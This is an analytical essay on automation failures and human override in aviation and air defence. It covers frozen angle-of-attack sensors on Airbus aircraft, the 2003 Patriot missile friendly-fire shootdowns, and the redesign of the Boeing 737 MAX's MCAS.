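On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark, pitched down at 35,000 feet in clear, smooth air. Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reproduces the NTSB's account, lists minor injuries to 22 of the 124 people on board. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, according to the summary of the NTSB's January 2026 preliminary report in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset*. AirlineGeeks' *A320’s Sudden Descent Linked to Faulty Computer*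 (2025) reported that the crew diverted to Tampa, where 15 people went to hospital.

The A320's computers use a different angle-of-attack algorithm, without the 1.2-second hold, and the ATSB had concluded that spikes like those on Qantas 72 would not have significantly affected it. On JetBlue 1230, the fault seems to have been in a flight control computer. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset causes injuries* quotes the airline's report to the FAA, which identifies the second elevator aileron computer (ELAC) as the cause. Mechanics replaced it. Corrupted data inside the computer is suspected, but the airline's report does not explain how it failed.

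On Qantas 72, by contrast, the flight control computers' software was uncorrupted, and tests found no fault in the computers that could have caused the pitch-downs. They responded as designed to false angle-of-attack data that came from outside them.

The recovery also differed. The JetBlue autopilot stayed engaged, and the BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* records that it corrected the pitch-down after four or five seconds. According to the notice, the event probably occurred as control switched from one ELAC to another. On JetBlue 1230, then, one part of the automation corrected an unwanted command from another, rather than a protection overriding the pilot.

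An airworthiness directive, part of which AeroInside reproduces, required airlines to modify aircraft with the affected ELACs and prohibited them from fitting those computers again. The remedy for Qantas 72 was better filtering of sensor data, which would not protect an aircraft from a computer that corrupts data after receiving it.

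## Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors outvoted the correct one

On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa Flight 1829, an Airbus A321 with 109 people on board, was climbing out of Bilbao for Munich when two of its three angle-of-attack vanes froze in place. On Qantas 72, only one of the three angle-of-attack sources had been wrong. Just below 31,000 feet, the Lufthansa aircraft's flight control computers lowered the nose in response to the frozen readings, and it lost about 4,000 feet before the captain levelled it. Nobody was hurt. The incident shows that adding sensors to a system like MCAS, which relied on one, would not necessarily stop it from acting on wrong readings.

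Most of the evidence comes from an interim report by Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU (2015). No final report seems to have followed. SKYbrary's *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014* still describes the investigation as continuing, and Aviation Safety Network's *Serious incident Airbus A321-231 D-AIDP, Wednesday 5 November 2014*, last revised in August 2025, cites no final report.

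### The climb and the dive

The aircraft took off in rain at 07:48 local time, with the co-pilot flying. From 07:56 the first vane's reading stayed at 4.2 degrees, and from 07:57 the second's stayed at 4.6. By then the aircraft was near 19,500 feet, where the outside temperature was −35°C, and the autopilot continued the climb.

Shortly after 08:03, the captain noticed that a band on his airspeed scale was rising unusually fast. The band marks the speed below which protection against a high angle of attack takes effect, so the aircraft appeared to be getting too slow. The co-pilot reduced the climb rate from about 800 to 500 feet a minute to let the aircraft accelerate. He then disconnected the autopilot and briefly moved the sidestick to lower the nose.

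The nose dropped further than he intended. Over 15 seconds he pulled the stick back through three-quarters of its travel, but the nose went from 4.5 degrees above the horizon to 3.5 degrees below it, and the descent reached 4,000 feet a minute. About 45 seconds after disconnecting the autopilot, he told the captain that the aircraft was barely responding. The captain took over and pulled the stick fully back. The nose rose, and the aircraft levelled off at about 27,000 feet.

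### Why the frozen readings became dangerous later

AlphaProt is Airbus's name for the angle of attack at which the protection starts, and AlphaMax is its name for the highest angle a pilot can command. Both decrease as the Mach number rises, because a wing stalls at a smaller angle when it flies closer to the speed of sound. An airliner's Mach number normally increases during a climb, so AlphaProt fell until it reached the frozen readings.

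When the vanes froze, the aircraft was flying at a lower Mach number and AlphaProt was above their readings. By the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot, the aircraft was at Mach 0.675 and AlphaProt had fallen to 4.2 degrees. According to Airbus's analysis, the computers were using an angle of attack of 4.5 degrees, which was 0.3 degrees above that limit.

The autopilot had delayed the protection. While it was engaged, the measured angle had to reach one degree above AlphaProt, or 5.2 degrees at that Mach number, before the autopilot disconnected itself and the protection took effect. In manual flight the threshold was AlphaProt itself, so the protection became active as soon as the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. Letting the aircraft accelerate was a sensible response to an apparently low speed, but it also lowered AlphaProt. Leaving the autopilot on might only have postponed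 the protection, because the autopilot would have disconnected anyway if the aircraft had continued to accelerate until AlphaProt fell to 3.5 degrees.

### Why pulling the stick fully back might not be enough

When the protection is active, the pilot requests an angle of attack with the stick. Releasing it requests AlphaProt, and holding it fully back requests AlphaMax. The computers move the elevators until the measured angle matches the request. With a working vane, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle, and the nose-down command ends. On Lufthansa 1829, the measured angle stayed at 4.5 degrees however far the nose dropped, so the command would continue unless the pilot requested at least 4.5 degrees.

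If the requested angle increases evenly as the stick moves back, the share of the stick's backward travel needed to balance the command is:

(4.5 − AlphaProt) / (AlphaMax − AlphaProt)

At Mach 0.675, AlphaMax was 5.8 degrees, so the balance point was 0.3 / 1.6, or about a fifth of the travel. After the dive, at Mach 0.79, the captain had to hold the stick about two-thirds of the way back to stay level. The first row below uses the BFU's limits. The second uses limits chosen to match the two-thirds pull, assuming they stayed 1.6 degrees apart, and the third uses invented limits to illustrate a worse case.

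| Condition | AlphaProt | AlphaMax | Backward stick needed to balance a 4.5° reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.675, autopilot disconnected | 4.2° | 5.8° | About one-fifth |
| Mach 0.79, level after the dive | 3.4° | 5.0° | About two-thirds |
| A higher Mach number | 2.7° | 4.3° | More than full travel |

Pilots have to pull the stick past the balance point to raise the nose. During a dive, that point moves further back because both limits fall as the aircraft accelerates. Once AlphaMax drops below the frozen reading, even holding the stick fully back commands a smaller angle than the computers are measuring, so they keep lowering the nose, which adds speed and lowers the limits further.

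Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, warned of this in an emergency directive, *AD 2014-0266-E* (2014), issued on 9 December without the usual public consultation. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) reproduces the warning that, at worst, the nose-down movement "cannot be stopped with backward sidestick inputs, even in the full backward position". The movement could continue even when the airspeed was above the lowest speed pilots are normally allowed to select. The captain of Lufthansa 1829 was able to stop it by pulling the sidestick fully back.

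### How the correct vane lost the vote

The A321's computers compared all three angle-of-attack readings, but as long as they accepted the first two sources, they used only those two to calculate the angle for the protection. The correct reading from the third vane therefore had no influence on the first nose-down command, and the vote did not start the dive. The computers rejected the third source at 08:04:54, about a minute after the co-pilot had disconnected the autopilot.

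The flight computers probably accepted the correct sensor until the dive because the frozen readings were still close to the true angle of attack. Before the dive, the nose was 4.5 degrees up and the aircraft was climbing at an angle of less than one degree, so the true angle of attack was a little under 4 degrees. It changed in the dive while the frozen readings stayed the same.

The computers rejected a source if it differed too much from the mean of all three. Suppose the frozen vanes read 4.2 and 4.6 degrees and the correct vane read a hypothetical 1.4. The mean would be 3.4, so the frozen vanes would differ from it by 0.8 and 1.2 degrees, and the correct vane by 2.0. When two wrong readings nearly agree, a correct reading well away from them is always the furthest from the mean.

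Using the median would not have solved this problem, although it would have kept the false spikes out of the calculation on Qantas 72. With two vanes stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees, the median could not fall below 4.2, however small the true angle became.

Voting works if sensors fail independently. Suppose, using invented figures for illustration, that each of the three vanes has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sticking on a flight. If the failures are unrelated, the chance that at least two stick is about 3 in 100 million. But if one failure in ten has a cause that also affects a second vane, the chance rises to at least 1 in 100,000, more than 300 times higher. A small proportion of shared failures can therefore cancel most of the benefit of extra sensors.

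The vanes on Lufthansa 1829 were all the same model and had flown through the same rain and cold air. The FAA attributes the jamming to water that froze under part of the vane assembly. The manufacturer later examined all three sensors with the BFU present and found no contamination, damage or defect that would explain the jamming, which is consistent with ice that had since melted.

### Fifty-five minutes to find the right switch

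The captain had stopped the descent but had to keep pulling back on the stick. The autopilot would not engage, and the protection had limited how far the automatic trim could move the stabilizer nose-up, so the trim could not replace his pull. The pilots checked that their airspeed was correct and searched the emergency handbook, but found no procedure that fitted. The two flight augmentation computers calculate, among other things, the limits on the speed display. The pilots reset them one after the other, but that did not help either.

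At 08:11 the aircraft automatically sent the three angle-of-attack values to the airline's maintenance staff. The crew began exchanging text messages with them at 08:24. A fault message pointed to the third angle-of-attack source, which was the correct one, and the engineers suggested checking the values and, if necessary, switching off that source's air data unit. The crew switched the unit off at 08:36. Nothing changed, and they switched it back on.

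At 08:52, after looking at the values, the engineers wrote that the first and second vanes might be frozen at too high an angle. They suggested switching off the air data units for both vanes, which would put the aircraft into alternate law, a mode without the high angle-of-attack protection. Five minutes later they added that switching off only the second unit might be enough. The crew tried this at 08:59, about 55 minutes after the dive began. The aircraft went into alternate law, and the captain no longer had to hold the stick back. The autopilot and automatic trim worked again, and the crew landed in Munich at 09:49.

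One switch was enough because the computers had already rejected the source with the correct vane. When the crew switched off one of the other two, the computers had only one source left and could not stay in normal law. Nobody on board could have known that the earlier rejection had made the solution simpler.

The cockpit had no switch for the protection itself, so the crew could disable it only by cutting off the data it needed. This was still a better override than the 737 MAX's cutout switches, because it restored automatic trim, whereas those switches left pilots to trim with the hand wheel.

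### The emergency procedure

Airbus sent airlines a procedure on 8 December 2014, and EASA's directive made it mandatory. If the aircraft is flying above the lowest selectable speed and the nose keeps dropping when the stick can't stop it, the crew must immediately switch off two of the three air data units. They do not need to know which vanes have frozen, because losing any two units forces the computers into alternate law. On Lufthansa 1829, the crew and engineers had to identify the faulty sources first, and their first attempt removed the wrong one.

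The procedure also allows crews to act before a dive. They must switch off two units if the red AlphaMax strip completely covers the AlphaProt strip in steady, level flight. They must do the same if the AlphaProt strip moves rapidly by more than 30 knots during a manoeuvre with the autopilot on and the speed brakes retracted. The Lufthansa captain had seen the AlphaProt strip move unusually fast while the aircraft was turning, so a crew with this procedure might have avoided the dive.

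Switching off the units removes the aircraft's protection against a real stall. According to the procedure, the strip marking the stall-warning speed may also be wrong.

### Changes to the sensors and software

EASA's *PAD 12-147* (2014), a notice dated eight weeks before the Lufthansa flight, describes an A330 on which every angle-of-attack sensor jammed during a climb. The autopilot disconnected, and the protection activated as the Mach number increased. EASA suspected a cone-shaped plate meant to shield the sensor's base from ice. In 2013 it had already ordered airlines to remove such plates from the A320 family, which includes the A321. Removing them addressed one possible cause of frozen vanes but did not change how the computers responded if vanes froze for another reason.

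After Lufthansa 1829, investigators found that certain older sensors, including the model on that aircraft, seemed more susceptible to bad weather than a newer Thales model designed for heavy rain. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2015-0135R3* (2018) records the requirement to replace them. For the Lufthansa aircraft's model, airlines had seven months from June 2015 on the A318 and A321, and 22 months on the A319 and A320. They had to replace the captain's and first officer's sensors but could keep one of that model in the standby position. Mixing models makes it less likely that all three sensors will fail together, but the two main sensors can still share a weakness and, if both fail in the same way, outvote the third.

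Airbus also changed the software, and the FAA describes an intermediate version as having improved monitoring to detect blocked vanes. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2019) then required a later version across the American A320 family, an estimated 1,250 aircraft. A pilots' union asked the FAA to cut the A320 deadline from 36 months to 24, the limit for the other models. The FAA refused, citing the overall risk and the time needed to supply parts. Some American A320s could therefore fly without this version until March 2022, more than seven years after the Lufthansa flight.

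EASA at first let airlines remove the emergency procedure from the manual for modified aircraft. Its *Airworthiness Directive 2019-0309* (2019) then made removal compulsory because crews might apply the procedure wrongly, increasing their workload and reducing their control of the aircraft.

### Correct data at Bilbao, missing protection near Perpignan

The same protection can prevent a pilot from raising the nose even when the sensors work. On 7 February 2001, an Iberia A320 approaching Bilbao met strong, changing gusts below 200 feet and was descending at about 1,200 feet a minute. Both pilots pulled back, and the captain selected full thrust to abandon the landing, but the protection limited their nose-up command. The aircraft hit the runway slightly nose-down, at a peak vertical acceleration of 4.75 g, and the nose gear collapsed. CIAIAC's *Accident of aircraft Airbus A-320-214, registration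 EC-HKJ, at Bilbao Airport* (2006), the Spanish investigation report, records 25 injuries, one of them serious. It attributes the accident to the way the protection responded to gusts combined with simultaneous inputs from both pilots, a combination the design had not taken into account. FlightGlobal reported that the protection was too sensitive to sudden changes in angle of attack combined with rapid stick movements. French regulators told crews to approach faster and with less than full flap in gusty conditions, and to abandon a manual landing if a sink-rate warning sounded below 200 feet. DGAC's *Airworthiness Directive 2001-508(B)* (2001) then required new software by the end of 2002.

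Frozen vanes can also prevent the protection from acting when an aircraft needs it. On 27 November 2008, an A320 stalled and crashed into the Mediterranean near Perpignan during a check flight at the end of a lease, killing all seven people on board. Three days earlier, maintenance workers had rinsed the aircraft without covering its angle-of-attack sensors. According to AINonline's *Accident A320 Crew Did Not Notice Jammed AOA Probes* (2010), water entered two of them and froze at altitude. Unaware that the vanes were stuck, the pilots slowed the aircraft at low height to check its low-speed protection. Its true angle of attack increased, but the frozen readings did not. The lower Mach number also raised the angle at which the protection would start, so the readings never reached it. AINonline reports that the BEA mainly blamed the pilots for improvising the checks, which left them too busy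 to notice the jammed sensors. The Flight Safety Foundation adds that the crew lacked training and experience in such flights. The checks were also dangerous because they relied on the protection to prevent a stall, at a height that left little room to recover if it failed.

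## Patriot missiles in 2003: aircraft shot down when crews did not overrule the system

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three people on board. In both cases the Patriot software had reported an enemy missile that did not exist. Unlike the 737 MAX pilots, who kept correcting a system that acted again each time, the Patriot crews never corrected theirs. They had learned to trust the software and had little other information. In the second case, an officer's order triggered the launch, although he had not meant it as an order to fire.

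### How a battery classifies a track and fires

A Patriot battery's radar keeps a running record, called a track, of the position and movement of each object it detects. Software compares the track with stored criteria and assigns it a class, such as aircraft, cruise missile or tactical ballistic missile (a short-range rocket that falls on its target from high altitude). Another class is the anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals and so threatens the battery itself. The operators see a symbol for the assigned class, so their beliefs about the object depend largely on the software.

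The software also uses IFF ("identification friend or foe"). The battery's interrogator sends a coded signal, and a transponder on a friendly aircraft answers it. The two IFF modes relevant here are Mode 1, which is unencrypted, and Mode 4, which is encrypted. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply could mean either an enemy missile or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

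Two people run a Patriot battery from consoles in a van called the engagement control station. They answer to a battalion command post, where a tactical director coordinates several batteries.

Patriot has two firing modes, as the US Army psychologist John Hawley explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, which is operation by consent, level five on Sheridan's scale. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is operation by veto, level six. In either mode, an operator can abort the missile in flight. A launcher on standby can't fire, even in automatic mode, until someone returns it to ready.

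Semi-automatic mode, in which operators must approve each engagement, gives no extra protection if they approve whatever the software recommends. Such a crew would fire at the same tracks as a crew in automatic mode that never used its veto.

### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, two RAF Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The second had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it at about 17,900 feet, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry.

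The Patriot crew had been watching for ballistic missiles. As the Tornado descended, its flight path met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the crew's display showed one coming straight at them. The system sent an IFF query and received no reply. The crew launched in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

The criteria were very broad because they covered the many types of anti-radiation missile available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

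Ground crew had checked the Tornado's Mode 4 before engine start and found it working, but the board found no firm evidence that the transponder answered any query during the mission. It concluded that the equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The Tornado's crew could follow the procedures for flying with a failed IFF only if they knew about the failure. The battery's Mode 4 interrogator was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. The board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would not have helped if the power failure had disabled the whole transponder.

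The battery also lacked its communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working if they had had a better picture of the surrounding airspace.

The accounts of the firing mode do not quite match. The British summary does not name the mode, but it describes a crew who had to decide whether to engage and then launched the missile, which sounds like semi-automatic mode. Hawley writes that a precaution introduced after the accident let batteries "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests they were already using it. Nobody challenged the classification in either case, but the mode determines whether the crew's error was authorising the launch (semi-automatic) or not stopping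 it (automatic).

Estimates of the time available also differ. The British board put it at about one minute, while Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, puts it at less than 10 seconds. Hawley gives that figure in a passage about ballistic missiles, where the Tornado is an odd example because the software had classified it as something else. The British figure is probably better, because the board had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements from both countries. It is also more relevant to whether the crew could have done anything. The board found that if they had delayed firing, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore probably have been enough, even if the crew could not identify the object, but their training discouraged it.

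*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failure of the Tornado's transponder. The British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004), however, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the aircraft, and listed the transponder among several contributory factors. The British account fits the evidence better. A working Mode 4 reply would have prevented the engagement, but a broken transponder was dangerous only because the software's criteria were broad enough to include a descending aircraft.

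McCarthy (2013) examined the Tornado accident in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, using a method that looks for unsafe interactions between parts of a system as well as broken parts. The method suits this case because the battery's software applied the criteria it had, the battery's crew followed their rules, and the Tornado's crew flew the published speeds and heights for returning to base. Planners had set those speeds and heights without allowing for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

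### The F/A-18

After the Tornado accident, commanders wanted a second look at each target before a battery fired. They had batteries put their launchers on standby but keep the system in automatic mode. The software could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot radar produced a false ballistic missile track, which Hawley attributes to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion command post wanted the batteries to prepare to engage, so he ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The tactical director either did not know which mode they were in or forgot under pressure.

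The Register (2004) reports that two Patriots brought down the F/A-18 of Lieutenant Nathan White as he returned to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk. According to Hawley, the Patriot switched on its own seeker as it approached the predicted position of the ballistic missile. There was nothing there, but the seeker found White's aircraft nearby.

Hawley's earlier report instead describes the system misclassifying the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. The difference affects how much a better IFF system could have helped. A correct transponder reply might have prevented the launch if the radar had misclassified the aircraft itself, but if the track came from interference, there was no transponder at that position to reply. The lack of a reply would then have been consistent with a real missile. Neither account gives the state of the aircraft's transponder or the time available to the crew.

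The tactical director's order was a clear case of mode confusion. Because the launchers were on standby, the order to make them ready was the last human step before firing, but it sounded like a preparation. Semi-automatic mode would have required a separate command to fire, making the decision obvious. Hawley, however, considers that mode too slow against ballistic missiles.

An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after launch and had not done so. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft. His objection is persuasive for the crew, who believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile and had no reason to abort. The tactical director may have had better information, but Hawley does not describe the evidence that the board saw.

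### The F-16 that fired on a battery

In a third incident, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to a US F-16, and the F-16 fired on the battery. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, says in its public summary that the battery was "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system".

The false identification described in the summary therefore occurred on the aircraft's side, and the human decision was to fire on the radar. The summary does not give the battery's classification of the F-16, the state of the IFF equipment, the firing mode or the time available. It counts only the other two incidents as Patriot firings, so this one is no evidence of whether operators would have vetoed a launch.

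CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reports that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15Es on 2 March 2026, during the US war with Iran, and that all six crew members survived. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* blamed at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter. According to Valduga's *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (September 2026), experts who studied images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the aircraft, but the public record still did not fully explain the misidentification.

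### What the 18 per cent counts

The Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's fratricide rate in the 2003 war at 18 per cent of engagements. US units made 11 engagements, nine against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The rate leaves out the F-16 incident because the battery did not fire, and it does not measure the share of friendly aircraft that came under attack.

Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the same 30 days, so the two shootdowns amount to one per 20,500 sorties, or about 0.005 per cent. The rate per engagement was much higher because there were very few real missiles to shoot at. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, the fratricide rate per engagement would have been about 0.2 per cent. The actual rate per engagement is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 2 to 52 per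 cent, because there were only eleven engagements.

The Defense Science Board similarly pointed out that, with about 60 batteries and so many flights, there were potentially millions of chances for a battery to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare failure was likely to happen somewhere. Largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq friendly sorties outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

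The Board also found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had had the resolve to fix it. The air defence systems shared much less information than commanders tended to assume, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The Board recommended fixing the IFF problems, improving how the systems shared information, giving operators more control over Patriot's major actions and creating safe corridors for returning aircraft.

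### "Undisciplined automation"

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews had come to put what he called "absolute trust in automation". Hawley and his colleagues spent several months reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train.

The accidents were traced to "undisciplined automation", a term Hawley uses for automation that designers build, and users adopt, without enough regard for its effect on human performance. Patriot's designers automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. They paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether people could do them or how to train people for them.

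Hawley says a contractor's engineer told him that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system built to destroy nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where few friendly aircraft could get in the way. Patriot worked at lower altitudes, in much more crowded skies. Hawley took part in early studies that found the automatic mode unsuitable against aircraft, and the Army first instructed crews not to use it. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed its speed against Iraqi Scud missiles. Patriot's apparent success then made the Army more willing to rely on the automatic mode.

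Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks. Software upgrades did not fully correct the fault, and training did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the errors, but nobody had tested whether they could. Many users believed that the system would never confuse an aircraft with a missile.

Crews also learned what Hawley describes as a culture of "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Training consisted largely of what the Army inquiry called "rote drills", and the Army often put inexperienced people in important positions. The British board, working separately, also found that the crew that shot down the Tornado had completed their training, but that it had focused on recognising generic threats instead of identifying false alarms.

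Psychologists call this excessive trust automation bias. It is a particular risk for supervisors, who spend long periods watching a system that is usually right and have few chances to practise overruling it. Vane described the work as 23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by a minute of panic. Most of the time, trusting the system does no harm, and checking it takes effort. When the system is wrong, the crew has to notice the error, work out what is happening and act within that minute.

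Hawley had warned the Army in 1992 about using the automatic mode, so he was not a neutral judge of whether the accidents were predictable. Vane had also assumed part of the answer by asking him how the Army had reached a point where such accidents were almost inevitable. His account was meant to show broad causes and did not reconstruct each operator's actions, so it can't establish how much a better-trained crew would have improved the outcome on either night.

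Other evidence supports Hawley, however. The Defense Science Board reached similar conclusions about operator control and training. Hawley also reports that when the Army later tested new Patriot software with another unit, simulated fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent". Because the problem recurred with different people, individual carelessness is unlikely to be the main cause. But the new unit's training had also gone badly, so the test does not separate the effects of software and training.

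### Whether the crews could have corrected the system

Patriot only partly fits the pattern of the other cases. Its design, the Army's doctrine and the crews' training made a veto unlikely, but the system did not undo a correction from its operators, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that it would have ignored a veto. Hawley writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". This fairly describes the result, even though the crew had the authority to intervene.

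The F/A-18 case is closer to the others. Commanders had put the launchers on standby to restrain the system, and the tactical director's order removed that restraint without his realising it. The system responded correctly to the command it received, but he had misunderstood what that command would do.

Crews had serious reasons to fire quickly. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none caused damage or deaths. Coalition commanders feared chemical warheads and wanted to destroy missiles at high altitude. Slower firing would have given crews more time to recognise friendly aircraft, but it could also have exposed the troops below to a real missile. After the F/A-18 accident, the Air Force required Patriot units to obtain specific permission for every engagement, even in self-defence. Hawley argues that this effectively took the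 units out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives too soon for crews to request permission. He attributes the absence of further missile attacks to luck.

A veto is useful only if the operator has information that the software lacks or has misinterpreted, so more vetoes would not necessarily have improved the crews' decisions. If crews had distrusted the software but had no other way to tell real missiles from false ones, and had stopped one engagement in five at random, they would have prevented an average of 0.4 of the two mistaken engagements and 1.8 of the nine correct ones.

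This argument for speed is strongest for ballistic missiles. In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew had about a minute to respond to what appeared to be an anti-radiation missile aimed at the battery. Waiting would still have been risky, since a real missile of that type could have destroyed the radar and left the troops it protected without cover. But several of the failures could have been fixed before the Tornado took off, without reducing the crew's time to decide. Planners could have routed returning aircraft away from the batteries, and the Army could have narrowed the missile criteria to suit Iraq. After the accident, the head of RAF Strike Command also recommended an IFF check with a control authority after every take-off, a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure, and a review of doctrine to improve liaison and airspace co-ordination.

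## Limited authority and guaranteed override: the redesigned MCAS and the rules

Boeing kept MCAS on the 737 MAX after the two crashes. The aircraft still needed extra column force near a stall to meet the certification rules, and Boeing had not proposed another way to supply it. In November 2020, the FAA required new flight control software because one false sensor reading could cause repeated nose-down trim (FAA, 2020).

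The FAA required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabilizer system not depend on how quickly the crew performs an emergency procedure. Boeing's original safety case had depended on pilots responding within four seconds. Under the new requirement, a checklist is not enough to make a dangerous failure acceptable, because the aircraft has to stay controllable while the crew works out what has happened. After reviewing Boeing's analysis and simulator tests, the FAA concluded that no failure of the redesigned Speed Trim System, which includes MCAS, requires exceptional skill or immediate action.

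According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), the agency's own flight tests showed that the MAX is stable without MCAS and can fly and land safely if it loses the system. The computers can therefore switch MCAS off whenever its data look wrong.

### Comparing the sensors

The original MCAS acted on readings from one angle-of-attack sensor. Each flight control computer now receives readings from both sensors and compares them once the flaps are up. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computer disables MCAS and the rest of the Speed Trim System until the end of the flight. On Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, the two readings differed by at least 59 degrees.

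Boeing could not set the threshold much closer to zero, because accurate sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can briefly disagree as the airflow changes. Errors below the threshold therefore pass the comparison, so Boeing added a second filter for them. The computer takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and the value it last accepted. If it last accepted 3 degrees and the sensors now read 3 and 8, it accepts 3 again. The accepted value can rise only when both sensors read above it, so one oscillating sensor cannot push it up.

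By the same arithmetic, the accepted value can fall only when both sensors read below it. If one sensor sticks at 8 degrees while the true angle drops from 10 to 3, the computer keeps using 8. MCAS might then be slow to remove trim it had already added, but the stuck sensor would not make it add more.

With two sensors, the computer can detect a disagreement but can't determine which reading is right. It also has no protection against two vanes failing in the same way, as two did on Lufthansa 1829. MCAS still runs on one sensor, with no comparison, if the aircraft detects a broken circuit in the other. The FAA accepted this because it considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable. If the second sensor did fail, MCAS could issue one command of up to 2.5 degrees.

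### One command for each high reading

Pressing the trim switch pauses the redesigned MCAS, but releasing it no longer resets the system. MCAS now resets only when the measured angle of attack falls far enough below the threshold, and Boeing has removed the five-second countdown. If the angle is still high and rising when the pilot releases the switch, MCAS may continue, but its total nose-down movement during one period of high readings can't exceed that of a single command.

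When the angle of attack falls again, MCAS now removes only the nose-down trim it has added since the pilot last used the trim switch, so the pilot's correction stays in place.

Consider again a pilot who restores 1.5 degrees after each full command of 2.5 degrees. Suppose the sensor comparison has missed the error, so MCAS accepts a reading that jumps to a high value and stays there.

| Cycle | Original: mistrim after the command | Original: after the correction | Redesigned: before the correction | Redesigned: after the correction |
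|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5° | 1.0° | 2.5° | 1.0° |
| 2 | 3.5° | 2.0° | 1.0° | 0° |
| 3 | 4.5° | 3.0° | 0° | 0° |
| 4 | 5.5° | 4.0° | 0° | 0° |

The redesigned MCAS issues only one command, so the mistrim does not grow if the pilot waits a minute before making a second correction. That correction needs to restore only the remaining degree, which takes five seconds of electric trim.

Boeing also added a condition that the angle of attack must go from low to high after the flaps are up and the pilot is flying manually. On Ethiopian 302, the captain's sensor was already reading about 74.5 degrees before the crew retracted the flaps, so the new MCAS would apparently not have activated, even without the comparison between sensors.

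Fehrm (2020) writes in *FAA recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* that correcting the reset alone would have prevented both accidents. He traces the error to the Speed Trim System, which had always reset when the pilot trimmed. This was reasonable because that system adjusts the column's feel around a trimmed speed, and the pilot's trim input sets a new starting point. MCAS inherited the same reset condition, but it responded to a high angle of attack, which the pilot's trim switch did not change.

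The Ethiopian flight data mostly support him. Without the faulty reset, MCAS would not have issued the fourth command, which began the final dive, when the crew restored power. But the stabilizer was at 2.3 units both after the captain's first short correction and when the first officer used the cutout switches. A crew that cut the power after a single MCAS command could therefore have faced the same mistrim and a trim wheel that was too hard to turn. But they would have been flying more slowly, and could safely have switched the motor back on.

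### A limit on the total, and a second computer

MCAS might still activate several times if a false reading kept falling below the threshold and rising again. To guard against this, the software compares the stabilizer's position with its position when MCAS first activated. If the difference reaches a set limit, the software disables MCAS and Speed Trim for the rest of the flight. Boeing chose a limit that leaves the pilots enough elevator to hold level flight and manoeuvre with the column alone. Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect the difference to reach this limit.

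MCAS still bypasses the column cutout, so pulling the column back does not interrupt it. The redesign instead ensures that pilots can always counter the trim by pulling back, however many times MCAS has acted.

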